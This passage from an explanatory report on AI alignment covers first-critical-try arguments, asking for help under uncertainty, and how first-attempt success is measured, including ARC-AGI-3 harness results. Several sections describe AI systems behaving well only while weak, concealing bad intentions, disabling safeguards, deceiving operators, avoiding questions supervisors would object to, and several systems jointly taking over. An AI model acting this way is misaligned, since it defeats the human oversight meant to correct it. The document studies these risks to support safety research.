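4. The conditions are so different, and people understand AI systems so poorly, that methods which worked in the tests will probably fail.

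The wider argument also assumes that staying with weaker systems would not solve the problem for long, because someone else would build stronger ones.

As the system becomes more capable, what it could gain by misbehaving also changes. Yudkowsky compares testing it while it is weak to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. They have little reason to steal the ten dollars, so their honesty reveals little about what they would do with the billion. Similarly, a misaligned system that could not win a conflict would have a reason to behave well during tests.

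He also cites cases where engineers prepared carefully and still failed. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993, after 11 months in space and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the relevant chemistry and physics, but a vacuum-chamber test on Earth would not have reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

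Having only one chance does not by itself make failure likely. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) points out that drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might be poisoned. People don't worry because poison is so unlikely. Readers of Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about his example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that failed to stop Germany's invasion of France in 1940. Germany also had only one chance, and its plan succeeded.

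Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complex projects right the first time, as with the moon landing. They usually manage it by practising in conditions that are safer but similar enough to learn from. The central question is therefore whether people can practise in a similar way with AI. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, likewise describes it as an open question how hard alignment is, what will happen before the first superhuman system, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

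### Avoiding a critical try

Carlsmith questions the premise that any single system will be able to take over. He thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop each system. However, those defences might depend on AI. If one system protects computer networks, another monitors the first and a third runs the armed forces, they might be able to take over together even if none could alone.

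AI systems might not need to coordinate to seize power together. A war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at the same time, or the first attempt could prompt others. Suppose a takeover would require five systems to turn against people, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five do so is 0.001%. But if the same training gave them all the same flaw, the probability could be as high as 10%. If the attempts happen months apart, people have more time to deal with one before the next.

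Yudkowsky objects that relying on several AI systems to restrain one another only changes what has to work the first time. If the arrangement fails, there is no second chance to design a better one.

Simulation might let researchers test the dangerous case safely. Some researchers propose running capable AI systems inside a simulated world, without letting them discover that it is simulated. If a system took over that world and destroyed everyone in it, the researchers could start again. They would use the simulation to develop a training method, then apply that method to a new system in the real world.

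Critics reply that the simulation would leave out something important. The simulated world might contain no computers, for example, so a system there would never face the choice of copying or changing itself, as a system in the real world could. Researchers might also make a mistake when they apply the method outside the simulation, or fail to contain a system that works out it is in a simulation. The simulation would leave fewer untested steps, but the containment would still have to work the first time.

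### Correcting systems as they are deployed

Advocates of gradual deployment dispute the claim that a misaligned system will be impossible to correct. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) compares its strategy for early advanced systems to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would accept that they may build or even release a misaligned model. They would prioritize safeguards that let them notice and fix it, in effect trying to keep the stakes low while they learn.

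The strategy works only as long as the safeguards survive the failure they are meant to correct. Operators could also correct Viking 1 until an update disabled its antenna. An AI system could deliberately disable its safeguards or deceive its operators. The strategy is therefore most convincing for early systems that cannot yet do either reliably.

### How much can people learn from weaker systems?

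*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argues that earlier experiments can help people prepare for it. For instance, researchers can already study small-scale examples of alignment failures and try to understand how current models work internally. Christiano also expects training to continue as systems gradually become more capable, so no method would have to make a single large leap from weak systems to powerful ones.

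Yudkowsky replies that he never claimed experiments were useless. NASA learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft and still lost Mars Observer. In his view, the question is whether people will learn enough. The two disagree about the quantities this depends on, which nobody has measured.

One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post suggested that each new level of capability carries a chance of irreversible catastrophe, which work on the previous levels can reduce. If there are five levels and the risk at each is 5%, the total risk is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. If preparation cuts the risk at each level to 1%, the total falls to about 5%. If Yudkowsky is right, however, the risk could jump at the level where takeover first becomes possible, and success at the lower levels would not reveal the jump.

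This may also make the disagreement hard to settle in time. In an exchange with other researchers, Yudkowsky (2016) was already concerned that they might be unable to test their differing predictions before the answer mattered. A flaw in a simple system might disappear as its predictive power grew, or a method might work well only because the system was still simple.

### Is there a sharp boundary?

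*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) rejects the idea of a clear division between survivable tests and a final critical one. In the book it responds to, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call crossing this division the central difficulty of alignment. The essay argues that AI systems have improved continuously, that different skills pass human level at different times, and that people will have better AI tools for defence and research as the systems become more dangerous. It concludes that each method has to carry over only from one generation to the next, and that failures should grow visibly before any could kill everyone.

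This argument holds that conditions won't change so much that earlier lessons stop applying. One of the book's authors replied that even if change is gradual, people must still move from conditions where they can observe failures and learn from them to conditions where a failure kills them. Gradual change helps only if people can correct problems faster than the problems grow. In Yudkowsky's account of the Maginot Line, German units did not all enter France at once, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between one unit and the next.

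Hidden misconduct is the hardest case for the gradual view. Suppose systems can reliably conceal bad intentions once they reach some level of ability, but cannot take over until they are far more capable. Researchers could then study only the weaker systems that get caught, and their methods would have to keep working on every system up to the level where takeover becomes possible. *A non-review* considers this unlikely because a system would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, and would have to care whether its successors eventually took over. The essay predicts that signs of such behaviour would appear well before then.

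The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of visible, survivable failure that this view predicts, but people at OpenAI had not recognised the significance of earlier signs. *A non-review* acknowledges that people might explain away a series of growing failures, and so miss every chance those failures gave them to correct the problem.

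## Can an agent recognise unfamiliar situations and hold back?

An agent that notices it is in an unfamiliar situation can ask for help, wait or fall back on a safe default, instead of risking a mistake it cannot undo. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, divides this into detecting the unfamiliar situation and choosing a cautious response. Simple forms of caution have helped game-playing agents and language models, but the detectors researchers have tried often miss the changes that reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal.

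Plaut argues for caution because training cannot resolve every ambiguity. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on a worktop that holds only mugs and ingredients. If it later finds a vase in the way, nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase matters. Adding vases to the training data would settle this case but not the next unfamiliar object. A person could watch every action, but that becomes impractical with many robots, and the person may react too slowly. A robot that asks only when it is unsure needs much less supervision.

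### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the shopping agent has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong final-sale jacket, a mistake would cost the customer 100, and asking the customer costs 2. Buying without asking has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the customer's answer always prevents the mistake, asking saves 3 on average, and the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 2/100 = 2%. But if its detector wrongly estimates the chance at 1%, the agent calculates an expected loss of only 1 and buys without asking, though the true expected loss is still 5.

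This rule requires a *calibrated* probability, one that matches how often the agent is right. Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Base models were well calibrated, but models trained further for chat were not, however capable they were. In both kinds of model, a higher probability still meant an answer was more likely to be correct.

Suppose a chat model gives a probability of 0.9 to every answer it gets right and 0.8 to every answer it gets wrong. A threshold of 0.85 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones. But if an agent took these probabilities literally, it would calculate error rates of 10% and 20%. If it asks whenever the chance of error is above 2%, it would ask about every answer. Its designers could correct the probabilities using questions with known answers, but the correction might not hold in unfamiliar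 situations.

### How detectors work and what they miss

One common detector is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that train separately from different starting weights. They tend to agree where they have had plenty of training, so disagreement suggests that a situation is new. The ensemble gives no warning if all its members have learned the same mistake. For example, if nine shopping agents have all learned to look for the "Best match" badge, they will agree on the wrong jacket when the badge is on it.

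A method that needs less computation uses the agent's own action probabilities. It treats the situation as unfamiliar if the highest probability is low, or if the probability is spread evenly over many actions. However, a network can give one action a high probability in a situation it has never seen. For example, the robot at the junction had an 88% chance of turning right at its first lone lamp, where it should have turned left. Having the robot ask for help whenever its highest probability was below 80% would not have prevented this mistake.

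Other detectors measure how far an observation lies from the training data. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a network to map familiar observations into a small sphere, then flags new ones that land far from its centre. The result depends on which features the network preserves. A harmless new background may raise a false alarm because it changes thousands of pixels, while a moved coin changes only a few and may be missed.

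### Lava in grids and in CoinRun

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents could avoid a danger they had met in training when it appeared in new places. The first environment was a 5-by-5 grid with one goal and one square of lava. Entering the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. An ordinary DQN agent still entered the lava in some unseen grids after training on 1,000 others.

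The researchers tried averaging the action values from nine networks, so that one network's error would matter less. If eight networks value a step into lava at −0.9 and the ninth at +0.8, the average is about −0.71 and the agent stays away. They also trained a classifier to predict whether an action would lead straight to catastrophe. If the predicted danger was too high, the agent tried its next-best action, and the episode ended if no action passed.

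Both changes reduced catastrophes, even with few training grids. But with more than 100 training grids, an agent that used only the classifier solved fewer unseen grids than the ordinary agent, probably because the classifier stopped some episodes that would have ended well.

CoinRun was harder, even in a simplified version where lava was the only danger. Combining the choices of five agents that had trained on 10 to 200 levels did not significantly reduce falls into lava. An agent can take about five steps to land a jump and cannot change course in the air. OATML, the Oxford group that ran the study, suspects that combining the agents' choices at every step broke up sequences of moves that had to fit together.

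The ensemble did help to predict catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues calculated an alarm score

$$U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five agents' estimates of future return, $\sigma$ is their spread, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each. After training on 10 levels, including the spread improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels. An alarm one step ahead is of little use to an agent in mid-jump, because neither the agent nor a person can steer it away from the lava.

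### Asking an expert about the moved coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied the CoinRun agent that runs to the right-hand wall instead of looking for the coin. At each step, the agent could choose its own action or ask an expert for one. The expert was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The researchers ran 1,000 levels and compared methods for deciding when to ask, at equal rates of asking.

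Five measures of low confidence performed about equally well, and all did better than never asking for help. But with these measures, the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it passed the coin, although the coin's position was what had changed. Deep SVDD did better, particularly when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking at random times worked about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the confidence measures, probably because the requests came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

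To find out how much room for improvement remained, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels, which would be impossible if the levels were truly unseen. Both far outperformed every other method. The controller that received the image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the agent's internal features, requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers concluded that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. If so, a detector that relies on those features cannot detect that the coin has moved.

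Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which the expert kept control for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple methods did best: asking when the highest action probability was low, and asking with a small fixed probability at every step. Ensembles and Deep SVDD did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to call the expert. Asking when confidence was low worked better this time, perhaps because an expert that keeps control can still go back for the coin even if the agent doesn't ask until it reaches the wall.

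Asking with a fixed probability works because an agent with the wrong goal takes longer to finish. With a 0.5% chance of asking per step, an agent that finishes in 50 steps asks for help in 22% of levels, while one still running after 500 steps has asked in 92%. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent, the agent would often die before asking.

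### Paying for help

Trinh and colleagues did not penalise the agent for getting help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a penalty for every step the expert controls, equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. Suppose an expert earns a reward of 10 over 50 steps, an average of 0.2 per step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.1 per step, so an agent that relies on the expert throughout earns 10 − 5 = 5. With $\alpha = 1$, it earns nothing.

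The agents had mastered their training tasks but had never worked with an expert before the test. To decide how readily an agent should ask the expert, the researchers simulated the test on familiar tasks. They trained a weaker agent on only a few of them and used the original agent as its expert.

The researchers compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask an expert in 19 environments, including Procgen games, grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several, and measures of low confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10. Reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with the expert present, produced substantially better policies for asking in 10 of the 19 environments. The researchers conclude that existing methods use rules that are too simple, although access to the test tasks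 may account for some of the improvement.

### Language models that ask or quit

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach language-model agents when to ask a person for missing information. An agent earned 0.3 for a question about a gap the designers had recorded in the task and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question. Asking therefore raises the agent's expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of concerning a recorded gap, since 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.1. A further condition kept agents from scoring well by never asking.

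The agents learned to ask better questions, and this skill transferred between domains. Their pass@3 also improved, though that doesn't establish an equal gain in pass@1. The reward can train an agent only on tasks whose gaps the designers have listed beforehand.

If nobody is available to answer, an agent can stop. Bonagiri and colleagues, in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), gave 12 language models 144 tasks that involved simulated tools. Another language model scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 3. These are the average changes, as Plaut reports them, compared with a prompt that did not mention quitting:

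| Added instruction | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit if it cannot rule out harm or lacks the information to act safely | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Proprietary models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, improved most in safety, by 0.64 points on average, but some also lost more helpfulness. Plaut acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of being allowed to quit from the effect of a general reminder to be careful. The scores also come from a single benchmark.

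### What theory can guarantee

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that an agent can avoid catastrophe almost as well as a mentor while asking the mentor for help less and less often. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent is never told how risky an action was, so it cannot learn from near misses.

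The proof assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, if the agent copies what the mentor did in an earlier situation, the extra risk is at most proportional to the difference between the two situations. On an X-ray, for example, a 3 millimetre spot and a 3.1 millimetre spot usually call for the same decision. The assumption fails for the shopping agent if it treats two jackets as similar because they look alike, but only one is refundable.

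The mentor must answer whenever the agent asks and must follow a fixed policy from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee is only relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance could be about 5% too.

An agent cannot rely on similarity between situations to stay safe if the mentor's policy is not learnable. The safe action can change so many times across a range of situations that the agent cannot use the mentor's answer in one part of the range to predict the safe action in the next. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in an ever-smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe under these conditions, even if the mentor never would.

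When the conditions hold, the agent learns which policies in the family best match the mentor's answers, and sometimes asks at random to check those policies. It also asks before taking an action that the mentor has not chosen in a similar situation. Learning from the answers keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar cases limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of steps $T$ grows, both the total extra risk and the share of steps that involve a question approach zero.

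They may approach zero very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, then apart from constants and logarithms, the limit on the number of questions grows as

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

For a million steps, this is 100,000 questions when $n = 1$ and about 720,000 when $n = 10$. An agent that uses a camera needs far more than ten numbers, so it could ask at almost every step for a very long time and still satisfy the guarantee.

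That analysis treats every step separately, but an agent's actions usually affect what it meets later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the approach to Markov decision processes where some actions are irreversible. With their algorithm, the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps. An agent that falls into a trap early could lose a fixed share of all its later reward, so the guarantee implies that such falls become increasingly unlikely. However, the algorithm needs exact distances between situations, which Plaut concedes is unrealistic.

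*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe default that always earns 0. The agent's trained policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. If the reward starts at 1 and can fall by at most 1 for each unit of distance from that situation, the policy is safe to try at a distance of 0.5 but could lose 2 at a distance of 3. The agent experiments close to what it knows, widens that area if it has more time to learn, and uses the safe default everywhere else. Its average shortfall from the best possible policy approaches zero if each situation comes independently from the same distribution. The agent still learns by making small mistakes, so the method is unsuitable when even a small mistake would be catastrophic.

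### Too many questions and no safe way to stop

Even with an accurate detector, an agent can ask for help too often when dangerous decisions are rare. Suppose the database agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 would each cause a loss of 100. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 9 useful questions and about 500 needless ones. At a cost of 2 each, the questions cost about 1,017 and prevent losses of only 900. The people answering the questions may also start to approve everything without looking. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the questions, but the agent would miss more dangerous decisions.

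Holding back also requires a safe alternative. The shopping agent can leave a jacket in the basket until the customer replies, but a database agent that quits halfway through moving records may leave some of them missing. A driverless car cannot always stop safely on a motorway while it waits for advice. In such cases, the agent needs to recognise the problem while it can still stop safely, or have a fallback that works from wherever it is. Kenton and colleagues' agents could end the episode because running out of time was acceptable.

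Asking a question helps an agent only if the answer comes from someone who can judge the risk. The agent that hesitated during the attack on Hugging Face got its answer from another agent.

### Confidence in the wrong goal

An agent that has learned the wrong goal may not ask for help, because the situation can look familiar. When the fifty-first shop puts its "Best match" badge on the most profitable jacket, the page can look just like thousands of pages from training. The shopping agent is confident, an ensemble with the same habit agrees, and the page is close to the training data, so none of the three detectors stops the agent from buying the wrong jacket.

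A more capable agent might avoid asking because it recognises that its supervisors would object. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably do this. He wants training to leave the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that asking helps it achieve that objective. He does not propose asking for help as a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment. Under his proposal, the shopping agent would treat the badge as one possible sign of the right jacket and check the size and price before buying. But uncertainty about the goal can prompt a useful question only if the agent's network represents the features that distinguish the possible goals, which the CoinRun agent's network apparently did not.

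## How is first-attempt success in unseen scenarios measured?

Researchers measure first-attempt success by withholding some scenarios from training, running the finished agent in them and counting its successes. Even a perfect score is evidence only about the kinds of scenario in the test. The badge-seeking shopping agent, for example, would pass any test in which the "Best match" badge marks the right jacket. The hardest parts are keeping the withheld scenarios unseen and working out what a given number of successes implies.

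### Keeping the test unseen

Test results can overstate an agent's success rate, even on scenarios withheld from training, if developers also use those scenarios to choose between versions of the agent. Suppose 20 versions each fail in 1% of scenarios, and the developers test each version on 300 scenarios. Any one version has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The developers need one set of scenarios for choosing a version and another, which they use only once, for measuring it. If they adjust the prompt or the surrounding software after seeing the results, they need new scenarios to measure it.

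Testers also have to state how the test scenarios differ from those in training. When a program generates every level from a seed, as in Procgen, a tester knows that a level is new but not how it differs from the training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend combining generated levels with factors researchers can control. For the shopping agent, a tester could keep every shop that prices in yen out of training, then report the results for those shops separately from the results for new shops similar to those in training.

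Testers must also set the rule for counting attempts before the test starts. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and testers quietly rerun each failure once, its score rises to 91%.

Finally, the test material may have leaked into training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, reports a possible sign of this in an earlier benchmark. Its puzzles are coloured grids, which language models receive as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The model had evidently seen similar puzzles, though not necessarily the hidden test puzzles. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that even a hidden one requires little adaptation.

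### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The foundation designed its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, to make such preparation less useful. It has 135 games, 25 of them public. The foundation uses another 55, called "semi-private", to test commercial models through the providers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately share few mechanics with them.

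Outside researchers usually have access only to the public games. For example, *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs to model unknown environments, tested its method on those 25 games, which have 183 levels in total. Results on the public games can be a poor guide to results on the hidden ones, as ARC Prize learned from one of its prize-winning entrants.

Each game is a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn, the player presses a key, selects a cell or, in some games, undoes the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The models' instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only how to reply. An easy first level introduces the mechanics, and later levels combine them in harder ways. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent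 can work out a new situation while acting in it.

The score compares the agent's actions with those of people who were also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent completes it in $a$, the level's score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 40 actions on a level where the baseline is 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. An agent scores zero on any level it doesn't complete. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. The final result is the average over all games. The maximum for one level is 115% according to the paper's text but 132% according to its formula. Either way, an agent can't score more than 100% on a game.

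*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that exploratory moves sharply reduce the score but internal computation does not, so an agent can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score. The score therefore measures how much an agent learns from little experience, which matters on a first attempt. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agent avoids irreversible mistakes, because the only penalty for a wrong move is usually the extra actions needed to recover.

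Ten members of the public tried each game, with one attempt each, although they could restart a level. The human baseline is the median number of actions among those who *completed* the level, so it describes a typical successful player. OpenAI, which had an interest in the comparison, estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers solved each one, which is closer to a pass@10 than to a pass@1.

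### One model, two scores

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one *harness* and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out the actions it chooses.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

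| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better at no reasoning effort than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The 99.9% is also the best of six results, selected after the test. That makes little difference here, because the other five are all above 96%, but reporting the best result could overstate the performance of a system whose results vary more.

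An earlier experiment suggests why memory matters so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded OpenAI models' private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

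The Standard result is better for comparing models because they all work under the same conditions. Someone planning to deploy Astra with OpenAI's memory features would learn more from the other result, which describes the whole system. Mixing the two is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness.

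Software around a model can also overfit. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three of the public games. On a variant of another game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on yet another, the score stayed at 0.0%. This objection applies less to Astra because OpenAI's memory features are general-purpose and ARC Prize tested them on hidden games. The difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from a change in what the model could remember, though Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation.

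Only a run without memory of earlier attempts can count as a first attempt. *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, a project by Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, separates these "cold" runs from those in which an agent has notes from earlier play. With its own notes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 public levels and scored 100. OpenAI's 38.3% came from a different setup, so the notes may not explain the whole difference.

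Scores have risen further since September. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so these scores are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if the same harness produced them. The benchmark now barely separates the strongest models, although some other new models still score below 3%. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike many situations outside them.

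### What an average can hide

An agent that succeeds in 90% of scenarios may sound reliable, but its chance of getting ten independent scenarios right is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

For a 95% chance of ten successes, it would have to succeed in about 99.5% of scenarios.

Failures often cluster in particular kinds of scenario. One shopping agent might fail on a random tenth of all orders, while another fails on every order from shops that price in yen, which account for a tenth of orders. Both succeed 90% of the time on average. The second is easier to use safely because its owner can keep it out of those shops, but only if the testers report results for each kind of shop.

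ARC-AGI-3's average score combines how much of the games an agent completes with how few actions it uses. An agent could score about 63% by completing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing 63% of the games perfectly and completing no levels in the rest. This difference matters to a user who needs the task done, because only the first agent finishes every game.

Counting several attempts can hide first-attempt failures. An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts has a pass@50 of about 92%, yet it fails on its first attempt 95% of the time. Pass@k is still useful alongside pass@1 because it can distinguish agents with the same first-attempt success rate. For example, if one agent always solves half the scenarios and never solves the others, while a second has an even chance in every scenario, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first agent's pass@10 is also 50%, but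 the second's is 99.9%.

Hamid and colleagues used this comparison on their grid-world agents, all of which had trained on the configurations in the test. REINFORCE raised the average success rate, but when both were given many attempts, the trained agent solved fewer configurations than the pre-trained policy. Training had improved its performance on some configurations but left it unable to solve others that it could solve before.

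### Starting somewhere else

Starting an agent from a different position in a familiar scenario can reveal whether it has memorised a single route. Hamid and colleagues also varied the starting position when they moved their agents to other rooms. In each room, they randomly picked ten positions that the pre-trained policy had visited in 100 runs, and gave every agent one attempt from each position.

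In the Four Rooms environment, an agent trained with ordinary PPO and one trained with the polychromic version, which rewards varied solutions, had similar success rates from the usual starting positions (89.2% and 92.4%). From new positions, the ordinary agent's success rate fell to 15.3%, while the polychromic agent's fell only to 88.7%.

The pre-trained policy serves as a control. Its success rate fell from 70.4% to 65.0%, so the new positions were only slightly harder in themselves, and most of PPO's loss must have come from its training. The comparison may favour the pre-trained policy a little, since the researchers chose rooms they knew it could reach.

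Such a test is fair only if the agent can still complete the task from the new position. The tester also needs a way to put the agent there, which is easy in a simulator and often hard elsewhere. For the shopping agent, a tester could start it on a results page for a different product. These tests measure how well an agent recovers in shops it knows, so they can supplement tests in new shops but not replace them.

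### How much 300 clean runs can prove

Testers of a safety-critical agent hope to see no failures at all. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes 300 test runs without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that failed more often would have less than about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without failing. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

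A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%. A test planned in advance to allow one failure would need about 470 runs to reach a 1% bound. Fixing the fault and rerunning the same 300 scenarios doesn't restore the original bound, because the developers have now tuned the agent to those scenarios.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high. An agent with that rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 jobs. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate must be under about 1 in a million, and showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

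The runs must also be independent. Suppose a tester makes ten purchases in each of 30 shops, and the agent's purchases in any one shop either all succeed or all fail. The 300 purchases then count as only 30 observations, and the bound is 9.5%. Likewise, an agent that completes all 55 semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3 has a bound of about 5.3% on its failure rate in similar games.

### Scenarios unlike the tested ones

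All these bounds assume that future scenarios come from the same source as the tested ones, in the same proportions. Suppose the 300 clean runs all took place in shops that accept returns, but 10% of real orders are final sale. The tests put no limit on the failure rate for final-sale orders, so it could be 100%. The bound for all orders is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. A similar problem arises if an agent recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

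If the test and deployment differ only in the proportions of each kind of scenario, the tester can adjust for the difference. When no kind of scenario is more than $w$ times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most $w$ times the rate in the test. For example, if final-sale orders are 1% of test orders and 20% of real ones, $w$ is 20, and the 1% bound becomes 20%. Running 300 tests on final-sale orders alone would be better, because it would bound their failure rate at 1% if none failed.

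Developers can't make this adjustment for a kind of scenario that the tests left out. They can estimate how well their training method copes with new kinds by leaving one kind out of training, testing on it, and repeating this with others. But each kind then counts as a single observation. If the agent coped with all 20 kinds left out in turn, the bound on its chance of failing with another would still be about 14%. Even that bound holds only if the next kind is no stranger than those 20.

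Beyond that, support has to come from knowledge of the environment or the agent. Chapman and colleagues could make claims about untested physics because they assumed the physics changes smoothly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret guarantee holds for any mixture of the levels their search can generate, provided the search finds the worst ones. In a small enough environment, formal verification can check every state the agent could reach. Each method replaces the assumption that new scenarios resemble the tested ones with another assumption, which can be examined separately.

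Examining an agent's network can also help. Trinh and colleagues found signs that the CoinRun agent's network did not represent the coin, which was a reason to distrust the agent if the coin were moved. Thousands more successful runs with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed this.

A claim about harm can also depend on limiting the agent's access. For example, the company could keep a copy of its records that the database agent cannot reach. The company would then need evidence that the agent cannot gain access to the copy, which is a narrower claim than saying the agent will always choose the right command.
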